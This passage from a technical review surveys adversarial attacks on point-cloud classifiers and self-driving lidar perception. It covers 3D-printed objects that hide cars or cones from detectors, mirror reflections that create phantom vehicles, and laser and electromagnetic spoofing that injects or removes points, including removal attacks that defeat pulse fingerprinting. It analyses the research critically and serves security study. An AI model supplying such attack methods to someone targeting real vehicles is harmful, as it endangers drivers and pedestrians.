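A limit of thirty points excludes many of the attacks that move points, because thirty is only 1.5% of a 2,048-point cloud and GeoA3, SI-Adv and HiT-Adv can alter far more. A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so it can cover a wrong label, such as a truck classified as a bus. PointGuard also has to classify thousands of samples for each object, although each 16-point sample takes little compute.

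Still, certified figures have the advantage that a stronger attack cannot lower them. In its original test, DUP-Net was 57.7% accurate after an attack deleted 150 points. PointGuard guarantees 53.5% accuracy against every possible deletion of 150 points. DUP-Net's figure is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and better attacks can reduce it.

### Whether PointNet is inherently robust

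Several early papers suggested that point-cloud classifiers might need less protection than image classifiers. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that simple attacks fool point-cloud classifiers, but that these classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers. Xiang and colleagues went further and proposed PointNet as a defence for images, attributing part of its robustness to max pooling.

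Their evidence came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They attacked the images with FGSM, using gradients from LeNet, a small image classifier. Then they turned each image into pure black and white, sampled 256 points from the digit, and gave the points to PointNet. The attack strength ε is the largest change to a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack strength ε | LeNet, original images | LeNet, black-and-white images | PointNet |
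|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.3 | 18.7% | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 28.0% | 63.8% |

This experiment compares a direct attack on LeNet with a transfer attack on PointNet. The FGSM attack did not use PointNet's gradients, so the experiment cannot show that PointNet would withstand a direct attack. In the same paper, a direct attack that moved points succeeded against PointNet every time.

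The middle column shows that most of the improvement comes from converting the images to black and white, not from switching to PointNet. At an attack strength of 0.3, the conversion raised LeNet's accuracy by 67.5 percentage points, and switching to PointNet added another 10.6. If the conversion uses a cut-off of 0.5, a black pixel that the attack brightens to 0.3 becomes black again. This would also explain why accuracy drops sharply at an attack strength of 0.5, where the attack can push pixels across the cut-off.

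In *Defense-PointNet*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020) repeated the claim that PointNet is harder to attack than ordinary image networks. They attacked PointNet directly, but with a single FGSM step, and accuracy on 16 ShapeNet classes fell only from 96.62% to 86.57%. Their defence trains a second network to distinguish the features of clean and attacked clouds, while PointNet learns to make them indistinguishable. The defended PointNet reached 96.35% accuracy under attack, higher than its 94.08% on clean clouds.

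A one-step attack that makes objects easier for a network to recognise is not a useful test. The network has probably learned to recognise the regular pattern that the attack leaves behind. Sun and colleagues' experiments show that single-step tests can be very misleading. An adversarially trained PointNet scored 72.8% against FGSM, a one-step attack, but 24.3% against a 200-step version with the same budget.

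They also tested directly whether max pooling helps. They adversarially trained versions of PointNet with different pooling methods, then attacked each with a 200-step PGD attack that could move each coordinate by up to 0.05.

| Pooling method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

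Sun and colleagues' own design, DeepSym, sorts the values in each channel and uses a small network to combine them all. Maximum pooling passes a training signal to only one point per channel, so the other points contribute nothing to learning in that channel. When the training attack used 20 steps instead of seven, DeepSym reached 47.0%, compared with 18.5% for maximum pooling. Maximum pooling, which Xiang and colleagues credited with making PointNet robust, is therefore an obstacle to training PointNet to resist attacks.

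## Physical objects that deceive a car's lidar perception

An attacker can fool a passing car by changing what its lidar scans, for example by putting an unusual object on another car's roof or in the road. The object has to work from many distances and angles. It also has to fool an object detector, which does a different job from a shape classifier.

### A street scene compared with a single shape

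A ModelNet40 cloud covers one object evenly, while a car's lidar scan covers a whole scene from one side, and its points thin out with distance. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated laser attacks, puts the horizontal spacing of measurements in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large set of driving recordings, at about 0.136 degrees. Neighbouring points are therefore about 5 centimetres apart at 20 metres and about 12 centimetres apart at 50 metres, where the back of a car 1.8 metres wide is only about 15 points across.

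The detector has to find the objects in this scene before it can classify them. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score, and the software ignores boxes whose confidence is too low. An attacker can therefore make the detector miss an object just by lowering the confidence of every box around it, whereas fooling a classifier requires making a wrong class score highest, because a classifier always picks some class.

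Before lidar points reach the neural network, driving software discards those outside the region of interest, groups the rest into cells and computes summaries for each cell, such as the average height of its points (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*). This saves time, because a lidar can produce millions of points per second. Most companies then combine the lidar results with those from cameras, a practice called sensor fusion.

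The lidar in the Waymo recordings completes ten scans per second, and the detectors in *ATLAS* use between 1 and 32 scans at a time. An error in a single scan may therefore have little effect, but an object that stays in place can cause the same error in consecutive scans.

### Where detectors use PointNet

Many published detectors contain a PointNet or something very similar, though it does only part of the work:

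- Frustum PointNets (2018) starts with a camera image. An image detector draws a rectangle around an object, and the program collects all the lidar points in the pyramid-shaped region of space behind that rectangle. PointNet-style networks then separate the object's points from the background and estimate its box.
- VoxelNet (2018) divides the scene into voxels. In each voxel, a small shared network processes every point separately and takes the maximum in each channel, as PointNet does. Convolution layers then combine information from neighbouring voxels.
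- PointPillars (2019) does much the same with vertical columns instead of voxels, which lets it treat the result as a flat picture seen from above.
- PointRCNN (2019) processes the raw points of the whole scene with PointNet++ and proposes boxes from individual points.

The theory of critical points applies only partly to VoxelNet and PointPillars. These detectors take the maximum over the points in each cell separately, so at this stage an added point can affect only its own cell. Whether the detector reports a car depends on many cells together, and an attack on PointNet as a shape classifier doesn't show how the detector's later layers will respond.

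Waymo and other operators don't publish the networks in their cars or the full details of how they combine sensors. Researchers therefore test detectors from academic papers, or the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware. These may resemble commercial systems, but nobody outside the companies can check how closely.

### Why a perturbed file rarely survives contact with the world

In a perturbation attack, the attacker sets the exact position of every point. In the real world, the points fall wherever the sensor's lasers, which fire at fixed angles, hit a surface. If the object or the car moves slightly, the next scan records different points on the same surface.

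Wen and colleagues explain that an altered cloud may represent a changed surface or may be an unusual sample of the unchanged surface. Sampling the surface again removes the second kind of change. SI-Adv slides points along the surface, so on a flat tabletop it makes only this second kind of change. An object can fool a sensor reliably only if its surface is itself adversarial.

Wen and colleagues modified GeoA3 with this aim. The new version penalises uneven spacing between points. After each update, it keeps only the part of each point's movement that is perpendicular to the surface, which is the opposite of what SI-Adv does. They ran targeted attacks on clouds of 10,000 points, rebuilt a surface from each altered cloud with a neural network, and sampled new points from it. The attack still produced the chosen wrong class for 19.65% of objects on PointNet, 11.20% on PointNet++ and 8.24%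 on DGCNN. GeoA3 had succeeded every time when PointNet received the altered file directly.

They then 3D-printed 15 of the rebuilt objects and scanned them, and 11 (73%) still fooled PointNet. All 15 came from the cases that had already survived rebuilding and resampling, so 73% overstates the success rate of the attack as a whole. If the 15 were typical of those cases, about 14% of all attempts on PointNet would survive the whole process.

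Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020) had tried something similar on PointNet++ in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*. Their KNN attack uses a different random subset of points at each step so that it doesn't depend on one particular sample. It also stops points from moving inside the object, where a scanner could not record them. The team rebuilt the surfaces and drew points from them, choosing either the surface points nearest to the altered cloud or points at random. The averages below cover six classes, including cars.

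| Points given to PointNet++ | Untargeted, all six classes | Untargeted, cars | Random target class, all six classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cloud, before rebuilding | 99.9% | 100% | 71.7% |
| Rebuilt surface, nearest points | 95.3% | 95.3% | 60.8% |
| Rebuilt surface, random points | 50.2% | 18.1% | 6.8% |

The surface is the same in the last two rows of the table, so the drop between them comes entirely from the choice of points. Much of this attack's effect evidently depended on where the points lay rather than on the object's shape. When Wen and colleagues reran the attack with a random target class, 6.24% of attempts on PointNet++ survived resampling, close to the 6.8% in the table.

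Tsai and colleagues also printed and scanned ten objects, and seven still fooled PointNet++. The failures were mostly complicated shapes and objects with inner surfaces, such as bowls and cups, where the scanner missed many points. An outlier filter did not help much against the seven successful objects, and PointNet++ still mislabeled 80.47% of the samples drawn from their scans.

### Attacks that change the surface directly

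A shape that sticks out by several centimetres is easier to build and to scan than a thousand tiny offsets. On this reasoning, Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, designed three attacks whose changes form one connected object:

- Perturbation resampling moves the points a little, estimates the new surface and spreads about half of the points evenly over it again, then repeats.
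- Adversarial sticks moves the most influential points away from the object and connects each one to the surface with a line of points.
- Adversarial sinks places a few points that pull their neighbours towards them, with a force that fades with distance, so that the surface bends smoothly.

They compared these with an ordinary repeated gradient attack, with and without an outlier filter. The table gives untargeted success rates on ModelNet40.

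| Attack | PointNet | PointNet, filtered | DGCNN | DGCNN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient | 99.1% | 56.9% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Perturbation resampling | 97.5% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial sticks | 93.8% | 86.8% | 83.2% | 66.9% |
| Adversarial sinks | 99.9% | 84.7% | 100% | 85.5% |

The shape attacks survive the filter better, but the filter only roughly approximates a scan because it removes points without sampling new ones from the surface. Liu and colleagues ran all their tests on files and left physical objects to future work. The shapes are also not always practical. The standard setting adds 100 sticks, and their tips can move by up to 0.5 along each axis, which is more than a metre on a car 4.5 metres long.

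A more direct method alters an object's mesh, the connected triangles that describe its surface. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced ε-ISO, which moves the corners of the triangles and samples new points from the surface to test the result. This avoids the error that comes from rebuilding a surface from points.

To keep the object looking natural, ε-ISO penalises changes in Gaussian curvature, which measures how much a surface bends in two directions at once. At a corner v of the mesh, it is

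K(v) = (2π − sum of the triangle angles that meet at v) / A

where A is the area around the corner. On a flat surface the angles add up to 2π, so K is 0. At the tip of a spike they add up to much less, so K is large.

Miao and colleagues support this choice with a theorem stating that if the curvature changes by less than ε everywhere, the length of any curve on the surface changes by a factor between 1 − nε and 1 + nε. But n can be any constant, so the theorem sets no definite limit. Doubling every length on a flat sheet, for example, leaves its curvature at zero. In practice, ε-ISO's other penalties discourage such distortions, and its Chamfer distances are small.

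The table shows how often targeted attacks still worked on freshly sampled points. Mesh Attack is an earlier method that also alters the mesh.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | 14.78% | 6.24% | 4.17% |
| GeoA3 | 19.65% | 11.20% | 8.24% |
| Mesh Attack | 88.10% | 94.79% | 66.79% |
| ε-ISO | 98.45% | 99.58% | 84.16% |

The first two rows match the figures from Wen and colleagues exactly, so Miao and colleagues probably copied them. In a comparison of defences, Miao and colleagues report other figures for the two attacks on PointNet, 32.15% and 40.87%. Even compared with these figures, altering the mesh works more than twice as often as altering the points.

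Rotation reduces the success of ε-ISO. Miao and colleagues compared two ways of making the attack withstand it. The first optimizes the object over random rotations and other transformations, while the second searches for the transformations that most weaken the attack and optimizes over those. In tests with rotated objects on PointNet, the first method succeeded 76.20% of the time and the second 82.50%. When they printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method, the rates fell only slightly, to 72.36% and 80.12%. These rates presumably average several samples per object, since scoring 50 objects once each would give a multiple of 2%.

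A printed object can fool a classifier most of the time if the attack changes the surface from the start. But these tests used 3D scanners that produce a detailed model of an isolated object. A car's lidar gets a few dozen or a few hundred points from one side of an object, and the detector also has to find the object in the scene.

### Hiding a car with an object on its roof

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced LiDAR-Adv, one of the first attempts to deceive a driving system with a physical object. The attack optimises a mesh's shape over many positions and orientations so that Baidu Apollo's lidar software fails to report it. When a car with a lidar drove past a 3D-printed version, the software missed it in all 36 scans. The software also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 scans.

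Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) objected in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that LiDAR-Adv fits each object to a few specific scans. They looked for a single shape that would hide almost any car when placed on its roof, where cargo is common and other vehicles rarely block the view. In effect, the attack adds points that must all lie on one solid object in one place.

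The program starts with a sphere made of 320 triangles and moves its corners, within limits that allow an object up to about 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre tall. It simulates the laser beams that would hit the object, adds the resulting points to a KITTI recording and runs the detector. It then reduces the following loss, together with a penalty for rough surfaces:

loss = sum over candidate boxes of ( −overlap × log(1 − confidence) )

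The overlap is the area a candidate box shares with the car's true box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss. If the confidence falls to 0.1, the box adds only 0.08. The sum covers all the relevant boxes because one confident box is enough to reveal the car.

Some detectors have no usable gradients because they record only whether each voxel contains a point. Tu and colleagues attacked these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 shapes, mixes and slightly alters the others, and repeats. On a detector that allowed both methods, the genetic algorithm worked about as well as using gradients.

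The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each detector missed. PIXOR is a detector that works on a view from above.

| Detector | What it does with the points | Object made for this detector | Object made for PIXOR | Object made for PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | Marks each voxel as occupied or empty | 77.3% | 77.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR, density version | Measures how densely each voxel is filled | 80.9% | 66.0% | 38.4% |
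| PointPillars | Runs a PointNet on each column | 57.5% | 8.2% | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | Runs PointNet++ on the raw points | 32.3% | 20.1% | 28.4% |

*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar perception, summarises the result as an 80% success rate, but that figure applies only to the most vulnerable of the four detectors. The two detectors with PointNet parts resisted the attack better than the two without. Tu and colleagues also built a version of PIXOR that differed only in having a PointNet in each column, and the attack hid far fewer cars from it. So although PointNet is easy to fool as a shape classifier, using one inside a detector does not make the detector weaker, and here it made it stronger.

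The attack rarely hid cars from PointRCNN when they were close to the lidar, but it worked better at a distance. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because PointRCNN can propose a box from any point. A nearby car has many points, and the attack would have to suppress the boxes from all of them.

In these figures, a car counts as missed unless the detector's box overlaps the true box by more than 0.7. If the detector draws a box of the right size around a 4.5-metre car but places it 80 centimetres too far forward, the overlap falls just below 0.7 and the car counts as missed, even though a following car would still brake for such a box. The 80% therefore overstates how often a car would disappear completely. Tu and colleagues also plotted the share of detected cars for a range of overlap thresholds, and the attack lowered it considerably across that range.

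Everyday objects on a car's roof can also hide the car from a lidar detector. Tu and colleagues placed models of such objects on car roofs, first unaltered and then with each corner of the mesh moved by up to 3 centimetres. They also retrained the detector PIXOR on data that included cars with random shapes on their roofs, then made new adversarial objects to attack the retrained version.

| Object on the roof | Cars hidden, unaltered object | Cars hidden, altered object | Altered object, retrained PIXOR |
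|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% |

Retraining cut the freely shaped object's success rate from 77.3% to 14.4% without reducing PIXOR's accuracy on ordinary scenes. Even the altered objects now hid fewer cars than the unaltered ones had before retraining, so much of the weakness seems to come from training data that contained very little roof cargo. Unlike many defences for shape classifiers, the retrained detector was tested against an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

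A PointNet classifier correctly identified the altered couch 93.8% of the time and the altered canoe 99.9% of the time, but the same objects hid more than half of the cars beneath them from the PIXOR detector. An object can therefore fool a detector even if it rarely fools a classifier.

Tu and colleagues ran the whole study in simulation. They write that an attacker could print the shape, but they did not print it or scan it with a real lidar.

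### Objects that hide from both camera and lidar

Cao and colleagues designed a single object that affects both a car's camera and its lidar. Changing the object's shape alters both the camera picture and the lidar points, while stickers and paint may fool a camera but leave the shape that a lidar measures unchanged. Their work challenges the assumption that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once, which is why engineers often treat sensor fusion as protection.

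Cao and colleagues' attack starts with a mesh of a familiar object, such as a traffic cone, and moves its corners by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. At each step, the program simulates the object in a camera image and a lidar scan, then adjusts the mesh to lower both networks' confidence that anything is there. A lidar point is either inside a cell or outside it, so the cell summaries have no useful gradient. The researchers replaced this yes-or-no rule with a smooth approximation.

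Researchers tested pairs of camera and lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware in 100 KITTI scenes, with an object 7 metres ahead of the car. The networks detected the unaltered object in every scene. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the altered object, so no rule for combining their final outputs could have recovered it. The test does not cover designs in which a neural network combines the two sensors' data earlier, because that network might still find the object.

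| Object | Longest dimension | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 1.0 m | 100% |
| Bench | 1.5 m | 100% |
| Toy car | 1.6 m | 91% to 97%, depending on the networks |

Random changes of about the same size to the cone succeeded only 8% of the time, so damage to the shape does not alone explain the result. With changes limited to 1 centimetre instead of 2, the attack still worked in 93% of scenes, and with half a centimetre it worked in 76%. After Cao and colleagues optimised the shape for a range of positions, the attack worked more than 95% of the time at distances between 5 and 35 metres. When they designed toy cars to fool one pair of networks and tested them on the others, about 75% still succeeded.

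In a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 105 people found the adversarial cone about as innocent as a normal one, and less suspicious than some ordinary cones with broken parts. The survey is a more direct test than Chamfer distance of what a passer-by would notice, and a worn cone in the road is not unusual.

The evidence from real sensors is more limited. Cao and colleagues printed an altered cube with 75-centimetre sides and drove a lidar-equipped car past it. An older Apollo lidar network detected the altered cube in 1 of 108 scans and a plain cube of the same size in 84 of 99. The difference is large, but successive scans from one drive show nearly the same view, so they are much weaker evidence than 108 separate trials would be. The test also didn't use a camera, and the researchers then lost access to the car.

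The researchers tested both sensors together on a miniature road, using a cone printed at about one-seventh scale, a phone camera and a smaller lidar. The networks detected a normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, but both missed the altered cone at 18. The older lidar network, which had not been used to create the attack, missed the altered cone at 17 positions but also missed the normal cone at 4. All 20 positions lay within a square that would be 40 centimetres wide on a real road, between 3 and 3.5 metres from the sensors. The experiment shows that a printed object can go undetected by a real camera and a real lidar together, but not that it would stay undetected throughout a car's approach.

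The attack requires full knowledge of both networks. An attacker could get this from open-source software, or possibly by buying a car and reverse-engineering it. Attacks that exploit the sensor's optics don't require this knowledge.

### Shadows and mirrors

A lidar can detect a surface only if some of its light comes back. Rough surfaces scatter light in all directions, including back to the sensor. A mirror reflects almost all of it in one direction, so the lidar usually gets no signal from a mirror unless the mirror faces the sensor directly.

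Kobayashi and colleagues presented an attack known as Shadow Hack at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In a lidar scan, a solid object casts a "shadow", a gap in the points on the ground behind it, and detectors may learn to associate such gaps with objects. A material that returns no usable signal can create a gap on an empty road. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) write in *Seeing is Deceiving* that the attack uses reflective materials such as aluminium mats to remove lidar points and mislead object detectors. As evidence for the attack, they list simulations and a basic outdoor sensor test, but no test on a car running complete driving software.

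Yahia and colleagues studied mirrors, which can do more than create gaps. If a laser pulse bounces off a mirror, hits another object and returns by the same route, the lidar assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line. It records a point in the direction of the mirror, at this distance:

recorded distance = distance from lidar to mirror + distance from mirror to object

If a mirror 5 metres from the lidar reflects its laser onto a wall 8 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a wall 13 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be only open road. The false points come from real reflections of the car's own laser, so they are arranged like those of a real surface. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

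In one set of tests, a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror stood between a parked car's lidar and a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone disappeared from the scan at all four mirror angles tested, and Autoware, running on the test car, marked the cone's position as free space. The software did not record the mirror either. A wooden board would also have blocked the view of the cone, but the lidar would have recorded the board.

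In another set of tests, the car approached an array of mirrors at 8 kilometres per hour, and reflections of nearby surfaces appeared as a false object. The detector was CenterPoint, a network published in 2021.

| Number of mirror tiles | Class reported by the detector | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unknown object | Low |
| 4 | Car | 65% |
| 6 | Car | 74% |

A larger mirror reflects more pulses, which makes the false object denser and more like a solid vehicle. The mirrors' angle determined where the false object appeared and how early in the car's approach. At one angle, it appeared only when the car was within a few metres of the mirrors.

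All of the experiments took place in a parking lot and on a campus road, at low speed and mostly in clear weather. A car in traffic would pass through the region where the reflection works much faster, so fewer scans would contain false points. Yahia and colleagues used a simulation to extend the results to other conditions, but fitted its formulas to measurements from the same site.

Sensor fusion should be more useful against mirrors than against the altered cone. A false car in the lidar scan has no counterpart at the same place in the camera image, so a program could flag it by comparing the two, as Yahia and colleagues propose. They also tested a thermal camera, which showed nothing unusual where the lidar had recorded a vehicle. When a mirror hid the cone, the thermal camera showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warmer road, though this contrast can fade in hot weather.

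## Laser attacks on the lidar sensor

Mirror attacks use reflections of the lidar's own light. In lidar spoofing, the attacker instead sends in light from another laser, or interference that the sensor's electronics register as light. The attack is called an object injection if it makes a detector report an object that doesn't exist, and an object removal if it makes the detector miss a real one. Neither requires access to the car or its software.

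### How a false pulse becomes a false point

A lidar's laser pulse travels to a surface and back, so a reflection that returns after a time t gives

distance = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds gives a point 30 metres away, and each nanosecond of error moves the point by 15 centimetres.

A basic lidar measures when light arrives but does not identify its source. Suppose the sensor fires towards a wall 30 metres away and a pulse from an attacker's laser arrives 100 nanoseconds later. If the false pulse is stronger than the real reflection, the lidar records a point at 15 metres and loses the point on the wall. The false point still lies in the direction of the lidar's own beam, at a distance set by when the false pulse arrives.

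Injection and removal are therefore much the same operation. An attacker can inject a car by shifting points along their beams until they form a car's surface, or remove one by shifting its points somewhere else. In 2023, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues removed objects by shifting their points so close to the sensor that it discarded them, as most lidars do with distances too short to time reliably.

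Injection needs much better timing than removal. In the first demonstration, in 2015, Petit and colleagues sent a lidar's own pulses back to it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, point out that this method can't create an object closer than the attacker, or in a different direction. A relayed pulse has already travelled to the attacker and back, so it arrives too late to register as anything nearer. To make a false car appear between the victim and the attacker, the attacker has to send a pulse that arrives earlier, which means predicting when the lidar will fire next. Removal can work without that prediction because almost any wrong distance will do.

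### From 60 false points to thousands

In 2017, Shin and colleagues predicted a lidar's firing times and injected about 10 false points. In 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues injected 60. A car close in front of the sensor normally returns about 2,000 points, but 60 were enough because the attack was white-box, like those used against classifiers. The team had access to Baidu Apollo's network and optimised the pattern of the points until the network detected a vehicle.

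In 2020, Sun, Cao and colleagues injected points in the shape of a vehicle's surface, without optimising them against a particular network. Detectors have to recognise real cars that return few points because they are far away or mostly hidden, so a sparse fake can also pass as a car. Zhang and colleagues give the number of injected points as 140, while Sato and colleagues give it as 200. Both numbers are far too low for a real car nearby, and the attack works only because detectors accept the fake anyway.

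*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) raised the number of fake points to as many as 4,200, more than a nearby car returns. The attack replays the recorded signal of a real object. According to Zhang and colleagues, it made the detectors PointPillars and SECOND report false objects in 51% to 98% of cases.

Sato and colleagues then injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, the older rotating lidar that nearly all of this research had used. They reproduced the outlines of a car and a person, as well as written text. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. They concluded that an attacker with this much control no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector, since the false points can look like a complete car.

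Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of light in *PhantomLiDAR*. Wiring inside a lidar can pick up interference like an antenna. The interference can resemble a returning pulse in the receiving circuit. It can also disturb the sensors that monitor temperature and power supply, which may cause the lidar to detect a fault and discard its points or switch itself off.

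They tested five commercial lidars and produced four effects:

- Distance errors of up to 10 centimetres. These did little damage, and five detectors kept more than 92% of their usual score.
- More than 16,500 false points on the VLP-16. In another test, the false points formed the shape of a pedestrian.
- Removal of a car from up to 5.5 metres away.
- A complete shutdown from 30 to 50 centimetres away, after which someone had to restart the lidar by hand.

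The 16,500 points are about five times the 3,000 that Jin and colleagues report for laser attacks at the same rotation speed. But they form a ring around nearly the whole sensor, which looks little like a car, and average about 46 points per degree. Sato and colleagues' laser affected only 83 degrees but injected about 79 points per degree, although the sensor may have turned at a different speed. The total therefore depends heavily on how wide an angle the attack covers.

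Jin and colleagues also hid the attacker's car from a moving lidar. The detector missed it in 87.2% of 500 scans when the attacker drove close to the victim, and in 83.5% of 200 scans when the attacker stood at the roadside. The victim drove below 10 kilometres per hour, and the roadside attack worked within 4 metres. Jin and colleagues put the range of laser attacks at more than 30 metres. Interference is easier to direct than a laser, but its shorter range makes it much harder to use on a car passing at speed. They did not test a commercial self-driving car.

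### Nine lidars with different protections

Until 2023, almost all evidence about laser spoofing came from one lidar, the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars, three from an older generation and six newer. Many newer sensors randomly vary the time between pulses or give each pulse an identifying signature, or fingerprint. Manufacturers added both features to prevent interference between neighbouring lidars rather than to stop attackers.

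The table gives indoor results for the seven sensors on which both kinds of attack were measured. The percentage is the share of points the removal attack displaced within the sector it reached.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |
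| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 (80%) |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | 206,000 (91%) |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | 113 (2%) |

The number of injected points doesn't measure how well the attacker could shape them. The attacker could inject a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, the points came in pairs at equal distances because the sensor read each false pulse as a return from both of its beams. On the Horizon, random timing scattered the 19,182 points into noise that hid the shape of the room but didn't form an object. The low figures for the OS1-32 are weak evidence about its timing because the researchers' laser didn't match the sensor's unusual wavelength.

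Sato and colleagues simulated a false car at 15 distances, from 0 to 14 metres ahead, to test how random sensor timing affects detectors. With predictable timing, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against five detectors trained on KITTI. With the timing randomness of five real sensors, average success rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

The distances in this simulation are probably twice as large as they should be. On Helios, the sensor with the least randomness, the firing interval had a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds. By the distance formula, that corresponds to 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The distances for the other four sensors are doubled too. The test still shows that scattering the points makes injection harder, but it doesn't measure exactly how well each product is protected.

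More randomness also didn't always protect the detector. Attacks on PointPillars succeeded 2% of the time with the least randomness and 0% with the next level, then 39%, 47% and 60% as randomness increased further. Boxes around stray points may have inflated these rates, because any overlap between a reported box and the intended position counted as a success. Sato and colleagues' results for this detector don't support their recommendation to use as much randomness as possible.

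The XT32 appears to send its pulses in pairs and use the gap within each pair as a fingerprint. It accepts a false signal only if the gap matches, which happened by chance for 113 points. That was too few to hide much but enough to suggest a car. When Sato and colleagues kept only 100 random points of a simulated false car, injection success fell by just 3% on average. Removal success fell by 63% compared with the VLP-16, because a nearby car that loses about a hundred points still has many left.

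Removal attacks still worked when the lidar fired at random times because, as explained earlier, it doesn't matter where the displaced points end up. Sato and colleagues' version, the high-frequency removal attack, sends pulses more often than the lidar does, so at least one false pulse arrives while the sensor is waiting for each reflection, no matter when it fired. The points of a real car scatter to random distances, and the car's shape disappears. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars in 100 consecutive scans, over about 10 seconds.

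The training data also made a large difference. Versions of PointPillars trained on the Lyft and nuScenes driving datasets still detected a car when only 10 of its points remained. Because they needed so little evidence to report a car, they resisted removal well but were very easy to fool with injection, which succeeded 90% and 100% of the time on average despite random timing. Versions trained on Waymo data or Apollo's own data were more vulnerable to removal but resisted injection better, with average injection success rates of 16% and 10%.

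### Road tests at 60 kilometres per hour

All of these laser results came from stationary sensors or simulations. In earlier physical tests, the victim approached at no more than 5 kilometres per hour and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. In the 2025 study *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car driving at up to 60 kilometres per hour from as far as 110 metres away. Their system found the lidar and followed it automatically.

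A person drove the car along a straight, flat private road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, and the attack was meant to stop the detector from reporting them. The team made four runs at each of six speeds. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian under attack at 60 kilometres per hour, next to the rate without an attack. The paper gives one set of results without an attack for all speeds.

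| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon (no fingerprint), attacked | Horizon, not attacked | AT128 (fingerprint), attacked | AT128, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

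The headline result, at least 96% success until the car is 20 metres away, comes from the Horizon column. The team chose 20 metres because a car needs about that distance to brake from 60 kilometres per hour, not counting reaction time. The car's speed did not clearly affect the success rate, so tracking a fast car no longer seems to be an obstacle, at least on a straight road.

The sample is small. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the lidar made ten scans per second, four runs would give about 24 scans in each row of the table, and 96% would mean that the detector found the pedestrian in one of them. The result is strong because the rows agree and the detector did well without the attack, not because of the exact percentage.

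The attack on the fingerprinted lidar had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without it. In the last 10 metres, the detector did better under attack than without it, which can only reflect differences between the runs. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker results at short range to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the lidar's signal. That may be right, but these runs can't measure how well a removal attack works, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without one.

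A new version of the attack, the adaptive high-frequency removal attack, clearly overcame the fingerprint at longer distances. It concentrates its pulses while the lidar is scanning the chosen object, which makes a match with the fingerprint much more likely. The attacker must know roughly when the lidar scans the object, but not the timing of each firing. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted lidars, the new version removed at least 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector, compared with at most about 20% for the original attack. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres away in 98% of scans for over 15 seconds.

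The team also injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. The wall had about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. This test used the older VLP-32c because random timing prevents this kind of injection on newer sensors.

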